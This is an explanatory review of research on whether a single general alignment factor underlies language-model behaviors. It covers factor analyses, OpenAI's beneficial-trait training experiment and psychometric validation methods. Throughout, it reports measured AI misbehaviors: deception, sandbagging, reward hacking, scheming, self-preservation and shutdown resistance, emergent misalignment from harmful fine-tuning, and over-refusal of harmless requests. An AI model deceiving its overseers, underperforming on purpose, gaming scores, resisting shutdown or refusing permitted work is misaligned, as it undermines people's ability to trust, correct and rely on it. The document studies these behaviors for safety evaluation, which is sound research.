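If a general alignment factor exists, more honest models should also tend to be better at accepting correction, refusing harmful requests and avoiding sabotage. Developers could then judge a model from fewer tests, and improving one behavior might improve the rest. In three 2026 studies that looked for such a factor, the first dimension explained between 28% and 60% of the total variance. Together with experiments that change models through training, these studies are good evidence that many alignment behaviors share influences, but weaker evidence that they share only one.

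### Three studies with different answers

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, from February, Petrova and Burden make the strongest claim for a general alignment factor. They tested 24 models on 37 behaviors, using 904 scenarios that often put a model under growing pressure over several turns. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the total variance, and they conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, much like general intelligence in people.

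OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, from June, began with a similar analysis of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The first component explained 28.2% of the total variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% when the researchers shuffled the scores. They concluded only that the evaluations share some structure across these models.

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers many more models but only eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark using item response theory, which accounts for how difficult each question is and how sharply it distinguishes between models. Among 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They prefer three factors.

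| | Petrova and Burden | OpenAI | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 from nine developers | 13 from OpenAI | 134 from many developers |
| Columns | 37 behaviors | 33 evaluations | 8 benchmarks |
| Scoring | One judge model | Various graders | Each benchmark's own method |
| Average correlation | 0.540 | 0.107 | 0.10 |
| First dimension's share of total variance | 60.2% (component) | 28.2% (component) | 47% (factor) |

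### How a low average correlation can hide a large component

OpenAI's first component explains 28.2% of the total variance, more than twice the share it would explain if all 33 evaluations correlated equally at 0.107. In that case, its eigenvalue would be 1 + 32 × 0.107 = 4.4, or 13.4% of the total variance. With 50 evaluations the share would be 12.5%, so the exact number of evaluations matters little.

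Much of the gap comes from having only 13 models, because small samples inflate the first component. If a real factor produced correlations of 0.107, the first component would explain about 22% of the variance with 13 models, by the formulas given earlier for weak factors. Chance could easily move that figure a few points either way, so 28.2% is not strong evidence against a single weak factor.

The results after an adjustment for capability are harder to reconcile with a general alignment factor. OpenAI removed the part of each score that it could predict from tests of science, mathematics and coding. The average correlation fell to 0.063, which by the same formulas should have lowered the first component's share of the variance to about 20%, but the component explained 28.8%. The paper gives the same chance interval as before, although removing capability should raise it by about a percentage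 point. The observed 28.8% is clearly above the interval even with that increase.

The first component could be this large because small clusters of evaluations correlate strongly among themselves and hardly at all with the rest. Such a cluster can dominate the first component while adding little to the average correlation. OpenAI found strong correlations between some evaluations of the same behavior, such as two sycophancy evaluations, but not between two evaluations of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

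Negative correlations could have the same effect. They cancel positive ones in the average, but a component can capture both by giving some evaluations negative weights. For example, the eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study have an average correlation of 0.10, close to OpenAI's figure. If every correlation were 0.10, one factor would explain 10% of the total variance, but in their data one factor explains 47%.

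The main reason is OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score lower on it, with correlations from −0.67 to −0.77. The average correlation among the three benchmarks is −0.18, but reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises it to 0.78. Scoring every test so that higher is better, as OpenAI also did, does not prevent such conflicts, because refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are both desirable.

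OpenAI also tested whether the shared variation could predict new scores. For each evaluation, it calculated the first component from all the others and correlated that component with the evaluation left out. The average correlation was 0.288, far above the chance interval of −0.098 to 0.097, and it was still 0.165 after the adjustment for capability. A single weak factor would give a similar result. If every evaluation had a loading of 0.33 on that factor, a composite of 32 evaluations would correlate at about 0.29 with one left out.

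However, similar evaluations can predict each other even if there is no general factor. A harder test would leave out a whole group of evaluations, such as all those on sycophancy or all those on health, and predict them from the rest.

With so few models, the correlations between particular evaluations are also unstable. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between resisting harmful agent tasks and recognizing safe behavior in records of other agents. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

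### Why 24 varied models give 60.2%

In Petrova and Burden's data, the correlations and the first component agree much better. If all 37 behaviors correlated equally at 0.540, the first component would explain 55.2% of the variance, close to the observed 60.2%. Of the correlations, 95.3% are positive. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a first component this large, because even if all models from the same developer behaved identically, 37 unrelated behaviors would typically produce one that explains less than 30%.

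Petrova and Burden tested a wider range of models than OpenAI did, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Their 24 models' average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 on a five-point scale. The five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the three lowest all came from Mistral. OpenAI compared only its own models, which shared much of their training and were released within about a year. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, which have counterparts in OpenAI's study, scored 4.53 and 4.28 in Petrova and Burden's tests.

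Suppose the behaviors have the same unstandardized loadings and unique variances in both studies. The average correlation would then fall from 0.540 to 0.107 if OpenAI's models varied about a third as much on the factor as Petrova and Burden's, which is plausible for one developer's recent models. Measurement noise alone is a less likely explanation, because the reliabilities of OpenAI's scores would have to be only about 0.2 even if Petrova and Burden's scores were perfectly reliable.

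Including a wide range of models makes a common factor easier to detect, but it also brings in differences between developers. For example, Anthropic may have worked harder than Mistral on honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the correlations could arise because developers apply similar training to several objectives.

The choice of behaviors also raises the percentage. The 37 behaviors include four about deception (deception, strategic deception, deception resistance and deceptive alignment), two about privacy and two about long-term sabotage. Deception and strategic deception correlate at 0.93, so counting them separately gives extra weight to much the same variation. By contrast, OpenAI's evaluations included tests from many research groups and used very different formats.

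The component is also less general than the 60.2% figure suggests. It explains 93% of the variance in strategic deception but only 22% in accepting corrections and 5% in sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Nearly all the models did well on the last two, so there was little variation to explain. Harder scenarios might reveal that these two behaviors are more strongly related to the general factor, or that they reflect separate tendencies.

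### The judge and capability

Claude Opus 4.5 graded all 37 behaviors, so some of the common variance could come from its preferences. Petrova and Burden checked whether it favored Claude models by having judge models from OpenAI and Google grade about 450 of the same transcripts. All three judges scored Claude models higher than other models by similar margins, from 0.34 to 0.39 points, which is good evidence against favoritism toward Claude.

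A halo effect is harder to rule out, since all three judges might share it. If the judge responded mostly to general quality, it would give different behaviors similar scores. Its overall scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings, but its reasons often differed from the humans' reasons. When humans and the judge marked which problematic behaviors had occurred, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Repeating the factor analysis with a different judge for each behavior would show how much any halo effect matters.

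A larger concern is that the general factor may partly reflect capability. For 19 of the models, Petrova and Burden correlated scores on the factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72, so capability and the factor share about 52% of their variance. With so few models, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from roughly 16% to 78%.

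The factor analysis was not repeated after removing capability, but the reported figures allow a rough estimate. If capability is related to the behaviors only through the first component, removing capability would leave a component that explains about 42% of the remaining variance. Capability therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the general factor. The correlation also does not show that capability improves alignment, because the developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on alignment training.

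### The self-preservation exception

Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading on the first component, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that models scoring high on the general factor show less self-preserving behavior and that pursuing goals may be in tension with accepting shutdown.

Their scoring rules imply the opposite direction. In one scenario, a user asks whether the model would want its developers to remove a kill switch. A model that clearly supports keeping it gets a 5, and one that argues against human control gets a 1. If all the self-preservation scenarios are scored this way, a negative loading means that models with better scores on other behaviors were slightly more self-preserving.

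The loading is too close to zero to support either interpretation. It corresponds to about 1% of the variance in self-preservation scores, and with 24 models its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.49 to 0.30. The strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and any other behavior, −0.26, could also easily arise by chance. The data suggest at most that self-preservation is unrelated to the general factor. If so, a good overall alignment score would be of little use in predicting whether a model resists shutdown, and developers would have to test for shutdown resistance separately.

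### Refusal and truthfulness

In the largest study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.01), which gives little support to a general factor that covers both. Contextual harm correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so a broader factor could connect those two.

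The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. The one-factor model fits badly, with a root-mean-square error of approximation of 0.32. Three factors bring the comparative fit index to 0.97, above the conventional minimum of 0.95 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use. But parallel analysis gives three factors in one version and two in another. When they analyzed the individual questions instead of the eight ability estimates, two factors also scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They therefore describe "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

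The third factor could also come partly from how the benchmarks are scored. It depends mainly on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a benchmark about health. Only these two of the eight benchmarks use string matching, which looks for particular phrases in an answer. A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both. Grading the same answers with a judge model would show whether the factor remains.

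A narrower set of tests can make safety look one-dimensional. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found a first eigenvalue 7.37 times as large as the second. It concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. This is compatible with the three factors, because MultiJail only tests whether models refuse harmful requests. It cannot show whether truthfulness or responses to harmless requests belong to the same dimension.

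### OpenAI's training experiment

OpenAI then tested whether training could improve many alignment behaviors at once. The researchers had a language model generate realistic conversations that target 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, with these conversations as 5% of the training data and OpenAI's standard mixture as the other 95%. In the conversations, they rewarded responses that showed the beneficial traits. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, all on the standard mixture.

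OpenAI evaluated both models on 53 public and internal tests built independently of the training data. The model with beneficial-trait training did better on 44 of them, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three regressions were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. According to OpenAI's blog post on the study, the transfer from health initially surprised the researchers.

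These results are stronger evidence of a shared influence than correlations between models are. Models from different developers differ in size, data and many training decisions, any of which could make behaviors correlate. The two models compared here differ in 5% of their training, so that difference is the most likely cause of the broad improvement. The health-only result also makes it unlikely that the model just learned the right answers for each domain.

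The reward mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven of ten representative evaluations, but none improved significantly when OpenAI used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. Rewarding the traits also improved 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user data, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognize artificial tests.

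The main weakness is that OpenAI reports uncertainty across test questions but not across repeated training runs. If one run happened to be better than another, many evaluations would improve together, so the 44 improvements are not 44 independent pieces of evidence. Repeating the training several times would make the result much more convincing.

### Why broad improvement does not require a single factor

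The training rewarded 15 traits, so it could have strengthened several separate tendencies at once. Training in truthfulness might have reduced deception, while training in caution might have improved medical advice. Restricting the data to health removes the overlap in subject matter, but health conversations can still teach a model to be honest, careful and open to correction. Researchers would have to train each trait separately to find out whether it affects the others.

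Refusals account for some of the improvement. On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. OpenAI therefore compared cases in which neither model refused, and the beneficial-trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of these evaluations test the trained traits directly, and on the other 13 the average improvement was only 0.06. The two models scored almost the same on anti-scheming and on deception involving a model's written reasoning.

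The trained model also became more capable. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a software engineering benchmark. OpenAI presents these results as evidence that the training does not harm capability. They also mean that better reasoning could explain part of the improvement on alignment evaluations, so the shared influence may not be specific to alignment.

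OpenAI also did not test the prediction, described earlier, that training that acts only through one factor changes each behavior in proportion to its loading. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) proves that this holds for any such treatment. If all the loadings are positive, every behavior should move in the same direction. The three significant regressions do not fit this prediction unless those evaluations load negatively or the training also affected them outside the factor.

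The ratio between the effects on two behaviors should also be the same for every treatment that acts only through the factor. Researchers can check this without knowing the loadings, and OpenAI's published results allow a rough test. OpenAI trained two models to give bad medical advice, one that had received beneficial-trait training and one that had received no reinforcement learning, and measured how far their scores fell. If the harmful training acted only through one factor, the last column of this table would contain the same number in every row.

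| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training | Second fall divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The ratios range from 0.15 to 0.89. The two health evaluations could differ from the rest because the harmful training targeted medical advice. But the other three also vary, from 0.15 to 0.59. Sampling error and the limits of the scoring scales might explain some of this variation, so the comparison does not rule out a single factor. It suggests, though, that beneficial-trait training protected some behaviors much better than others.

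Research on harmful training gives clearer evidence that alignment has several dimensions. In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow and harmful, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause this and measured eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, using only test questions from outside the training data's domain.

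Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often had very different profiles across the eight behaviors. If harmful training moved all models along a single dimension, those profiles should have been similar. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be specific to a particular run.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) changed one trait at a time, which OpenAI did not do. They used prompts or training to strengthen each of 24 traits in three models and measured the effect on the others. On average, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one, so influence between traits was common.

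Hunter and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating each altered version of a model as a separate case. Three factors explained about half the variance and reappeared in all three models. The first combined power-seeking with narcissism and sycophancy, the second contrasted caring about users with punitiveness, and the third combined honesty with cooperation. Self-preservation loaded on none of them, much as in Petrova and Burden's data.

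Desirable traits did not always improve together. Training all three models to be more cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to say they were sentient increased self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues also found that each model changed in characteristic ways regardless of the trait it was trained on. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, show less concern for users, and generally behave more like it did before its assistant training. Many behaviors can therefore change together because new training weakens what a model learned earlier. OpenAI's helpfulness control makes this an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's results, but a study without such a control could mistake the effect for a general alignment factor.

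## Criteria for calling a dimension real

Researchers who call a behavioral dimension real may mean that it is a reproducible summary of how models differ, that it predicts behavior they have not yet measured, or that it is a common cause of the measured behaviors. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible summary | Similar loadings appear with new items and new models | Replication in separate model families and with newly written items |
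| Predictor | A model's position on the dimension predicts behaviors that played no part in estimating it | Accurate prediction of held-out scores, agreement across methods, separation from capability |
| Common cause | Changing the dimension would change the behaviors | Experiments in which the behaviors move together |

No minimum percentage of explained variance works for all three. A researcher who wants to compress a table could reasonably set one, because a summary that explains 10% of the total variance leaves out most of the differences. But as the earlier examples showed, response bias can explain about 60% of the variance in a questionnaire, a factor that explains only 9% can predict a composite of many behaviors well, and a common cause can explain none of the variance between models.

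### Replication in new items and model families

To test whether a factor replicates, a researcher divides the model families into two groups, extracts the factor separately in each, and compares the loadings. Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how similar two sets of loadings, a and b, are:

φ = Σ_j a_j b_j / √(Σ_j a_j² × Σ_j b_j²)

By convention, two factors are considered the same if their Tucker congruence coefficient is at least 0.95, and similar if it is from 0.85 to 0.94. To check whether the factors hold up with new items, the researcher writes a second set of items for every behavior and compares each behavior's loadings across the two sets.

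A high congruence coefficient can mislead when all the loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 have a congruence of 0.88 with the same numbers in reverse order, although the two sets rank the behaviors in opposite orders. Shuffling the loadings in *Pressure Reveals Character* among its 37 behaviors would still give a congruence of roughly 0.9 with the original. For a general factor, a high value therefore confirms that the behaviors load in the same direction, but not which ones load most strongly. *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* (Korth and Tucker, 1975) examines how large the coefficient becomes by chance. Researchers can get a baseline for their own data by repeatedly shuffling one set of loadings and recomputing the coefficient.

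Low congruence can mislead too. The next table shows the average congruence to expect between two separate groups of models if one factor affects 37 behaviors equally. The values come from the earlier formulas for weak factors and hold if the models are independent.

| Models in each group | Loadings of 0.3 | Loadings of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 120 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

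With 25 models, each group can have only about 12, so even a real factor that explains 25% of the total variance would usually fall below the 0.85 cutoff. With 120 models in each group, a value of 0.5 would be strong evidence against such a factor.

Many studies avoid this problem by leaving out one part of the data at a time, as Contreras did with developers. This shows whether the factor depends on any one developer, but the test is easier to pass because most of the models appear in both analyses. Contreras also chose the number of factors partly by how well each solution replicated, which favors high coefficients.

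Leaving out tasks, as Zhao and colleagues did, does not show whether the factors depend on particular developers. Their planful factor could depend on OpenAI. In the published scores, OpenAI's 18 models average about 1.35 standard deviations lower on it than the other 60, and this difference accounts for 32% of the variance along the factor. Repeating the analysis without OpenAI's models would show whether the same features still group together.

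Estimates for single items are even less stable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench questions that best distinguished models in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated power to distinguish models. Statistical priors that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

### Predicting hidden scores

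Bi-cross-validation tests whether factors can predict scores that the researcher has hidden. As *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) describes, the researcher holds out some rows and some columns at once. This divides the table into four blocks:

| | Held-out behaviors | Other behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out models | A (hidden) | B |
| Other models | C | D |

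The prediction for the hidden block is

Â = B D_k⁺ C

Here D_k is the best approximation of D with k components, and D_k⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Multiplying by D_k⁺ is the equivalent, for tables, of dividing by D_k. If each block contains a single score and k is 1, the formula becomes A = B × C / D. Suppose the held-out model scores 1.0 on warnings, and another model scores 0.5 on warnings and 0.3 on refusals. The held-out model's predicted score on refusals is then 1.0 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

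The researcher repeats this with other blocks and other values of k, and keeps the k with the smallest squared error. If no k gives a smaller error than predicting zero, which is the average of each standardized behavior, the components don't help predict new combinations of models and behaviors. Related models should go into the same block, and so should near-duplicate behaviors such as deception and strategic deception. Otherwise the error will be misleadingly low, because the held-out values can be predicted from close relatives outside the block.

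Even a real factor can fail to improve predictions on held-out data. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (Owen and Wang, 2015) includes simulated factors that are large enough to detect but too small to improve the estimate of the underlying signal. Suppose a researcher holds out 5 of 25 models and knows every model's exact position on the factor. With loadings of 0.3, the factor could reduce the squared error by 9%, but errors in estimating the loadings from the other 20 models would cancel about half of that gain. With loadings of 0.2, they would cancel all of it, and predictions would be slightly worse than predicting the average. When there are few models, failure therefore shows that the factor is not yet useful for prediction, but does not show that it doesn't exist.

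*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used an easier version of this test on HarmBench to check whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 language models responded to 398 prompts. The researchers hid a random 20% of the individual responses, so each language model and nearly every prompt still contributed to the fit. The best one-dimensional model gave the correct outcome a typical probability of 72%. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reached 77%.

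Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench does not measure a single attribute. That is right for the benchmark as a whole, but much of the separation comes from the copyright prompts, where the answer probably depends on what a model has memorized. Without those prompts, a second dimension raised the typical probability only from 74.6% to 75.7%. The improvement appeared in all five random splits, but a developer could ignore it for most purposes.

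### Agreement across methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, researchers measure several traits with several methods and compute all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
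2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar for every method.

One of their examples resembles the search for a general alignment factor. In a study by Burwen and Campbell, 57 people described their attitudes toward their father, their boss and their peers, first in an interview and then on a checklist of traits. In the interview, attitudes toward father and boss correlated at 0.64, which on its own would suggest a general attitude toward authority. The correlations between the two methods tell against it:

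| Checklist | Interview: father | Interview: boss | Interview: peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Boss | 0.19 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Peers | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Only the attitude toward the father meets the second condition, because 0.40 is the highest value in its row and column. The two measures of the attitude toward the boss do not agree at all, so most of the 0.64 probably came from the interview. Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.540 also comes from one method, multi-turn scenarios graded by one judge model. A second method, such as applying fixed rules to records of real agent tasks, would show how much of that correlation remains.

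Noisy measurements can also make a trait fail. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test had a reliability of 0.28 and the ratings 0.82, so the correlation could hardly have exceeded √(0.28 × 0.82) = 0.48 even if both measured the same thing.

With 25 models, a correlation of 0.50 between methods has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.75. For three traits and three methods, the second condition alone requires 36 comparisons, and some will fail by chance. A study this size can detect a large gap, like the one Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings, but not small differences.

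### Invariance across prompts, languages and generations

A factor has measurement invariance if models with the same position on it have the same expected scores, whatever group they belong to or whatever version of the test they take. In unstandardized form, the factor model is

x_ij = τ_j + λ_j f_i + e_ij

where τ_j is the expected score on behavior j for a model at zero on the factor. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires the same behaviors to load on the same factors in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal values of λ_j, so that a given difference on the factor means the same in every group. Scalar invariance requires equal values of τ_j as well, and only then can a researcher compare group averages. Standardizing each group separately would hide these differences.

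The same models can take a test in two languages or with two prompts, which makes the comparison fairly precise. Contreras cites Xie and colleagues, who found that human questionnaires given to language models were not invariant under translation. Petrova and Burden used only English scenarios and acknowledge that the structure they found may not generalize.

Scores are harder to compare across model generations because the same words may not indicate the same trait. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models score much lower on the responsible factor, with a correlation of −0.68 between score and release date. High-scoring models use words such as "we", "please" and "thanks". If developers have trained recent models to write tersely between tool calls, polite words may have become rarer for reasons unrelated to the factor's other features. Fitting the factor separately to older and newer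 models would help distinguish a change in the trait from a change in what the words indicate.

Stewart and colleagues tested for invariance one prompt at a time. They sorted models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 within each band. On 13 of the 398 prompts, the two developers' models differed by more than chance produced in simulations. When they instead matched models on separate ability estimates for direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one prompt still showed such a difference. Much of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from combining different kinds of refusal into one estimate. But the narrower estimates use the same prompts, so they can also absorb real differences between developers.

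They found no such prompts when comparing closed models with open ones, even though closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, so a large gap in averages is compatible with invariance.

If the loadings differ, the factor does not have the same meaning in both groups. If only the τ values differ, comparisons within each group remain valid. Passing these tests is weak evidence when the groups are small. With groups of 21 and 11 models, a behavior's correlation with the factor could be 0.20 in one group and 0.75 in the other, and the difference would not be statistically significant.

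### Separation from capability and length

To check whether a factor is distinct from capability and answer length, a researcher adjusts both the scores and the chance baseline for those two variables. If the factor disappears, it may still summarize the scores reproducibly, but it adds little to a capability score.

A factor that remains after adjusting for capability can be an artifact of measuring capability imperfectly. Suppose two behaviors each correlate at 0.7 with capability and otherwise have nothing in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.49. If the capability index has a reliability of 0.8, adjusting for it leaves a correlation of 0.16. Many behaviors of this kind would produce a factor that explains about 16% of the remaining variance and looks independent of capability.

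The adjustment can also remove too much. A cautious model may write longer answers because it adds warnings, so adjusting for length removes part of its caution. Researchers should report the results with and without each adjustment. With 25 models and two adjustment variables, an adjusted correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.63, which is too wide to show whether a weak relationship remains.

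### Interventions that move the behaviors together

A causal test changes one behavior, or one proposed cause, and measures behaviors that the researcher did not target. It requires a comparison model with the same amount of training, several training runs for both the changed model and the comparison, and evaluations on which scores are not already close to the minimum or maximum. If the behaviors share a single common cause, their scores should change in proportion to their loadings. The number of existing models matters much less than the number of independent training runs, so a laboratory with one base model can do this test better than an outside researcher with scores from 25 models.

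OpenAI also ran the reverse of its health-only experiment, leaving health and science out of the beneficial-trait conversations. The model still improved on health evaluations graded with physician-written rubrics. The beneficial-trait model was also less affected than the comparison model by prompts that pushed it toward harmful behavior, but the two responded about equally to prompts for helpful health answers, so general resistance to instructions is unlikely to explain the difference.

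If training changes one behavior but not the others, the simple account in which the behaviors share a common cause fails for that kind of training. The training may have taught only a narrow habit without affecting the cause, so the failure is more convincing if several different training methods produce it. Training that rewards all the behaviors directly can't test the account, because the behaviors could then change together without a common cause.

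### The objection that cutoffs are conventions

Most of the cutoffs in these tests are arguably arbitrary. The congruence cutoffs are based on factor analysts' judgments of how similar pairs of factors were. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* calls the coefficient's interpretation "quite arbitrary" and notes proposed cutoffs from 0.80 to 0.95. Significance tests only partly solve this problem, because values below 0.80 often pass them even when researchers know the factors are different.

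Zhao and colleagues took their reliability cutoff of 0.70 from psychometric convention and their cross-task cutoff of 0.30 from typical results in human personality research. They set the cutoff for the intraclass correlation at 0.10. Ten of the 31 functional features have values of 0.10 or 0.11, so a cutoff of 0.12 would have removed nearly a third of them.

The objection is a reason not to treat passing a cutoff as proof, but the tests are still useful. Researchers can compare the observed value with the range that chance would produce and the range that a real factor of the expected size would produce in the same number of models. If the two ranges overlap heavily, no cutoff can reliably distinguish a real factor from chance. Researchers who need a cutoff should choose it in advance and report whether stricter or looser ones change the conclusion.

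### Three dimensions compared

| Dimension | Reproducible summary | Predicts new behavior | Common cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent traits (Zhao and colleagues) | Planful and deliberate recur when any task is left out. The number of linguistic factors changes in half of these analyses. | Planful correlates at 0.38 with task success. | No intervention | Planful and deliberate are good summaries of these models, pending a test on held-out developers. Absolutist is doubtful. |
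| Questionnaire factors (Contreras) | Stable across runs and mostly across developers, but scores do not carry over to scenario questions. | Self-reports correlate at 0.09 on average with human ratings. | No intervention | They summarize how models rate statements about themselves. Only verbosity shows signs of predicting behavior. |
| General alignment factor (three studies) | Large in one varied sample of 24 models, but one factor fits poorly among 134. | In OpenAI's data, the other evaluations predict a held-out one at 0.288, or 0.165 after adjusting for capability. | Training improved 44 of 53 evaluations, but it rewarded 15 traits at once. | Many alignment behaviors share influences. A single general factor is not established. |

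### What a study should report

Readers can judge a percentage of explained variance only if the study also reports:

- The denominator. The study should say whether the total is variance in single responses, in model averages or in adjusted scores, and whether the percentage refers to total or common variance.
- The reliability of each score, and which sources of noise the repetitions covered.
- The chance baseline for the same number of models, behaviors and retained factors. For ten unrelated behaviors and 60 independent models, the first component explains about 20%.
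- The number of independent model families as well as the number of models, with results when each family is left out.
- The results before and after feature selection, including how many features the researchers started with and why they dropped the rest.

Selecting behaviors by their loadings can make noise look like a factor. Suppose a researcher scores 25 models on 40 unrelated behaviors and keeps the ten with the strongest loadings on the first component. One component would explain roughly 35% of the variance in those ten, compared with about 25% for ten behaviors chosen at random. It would probably pass an ordinary parallel analysis of the ten. To get a fair baseline, the researcher has to shuffle the full table of 40 behaviors and repeat the selection on every shuffled copy.
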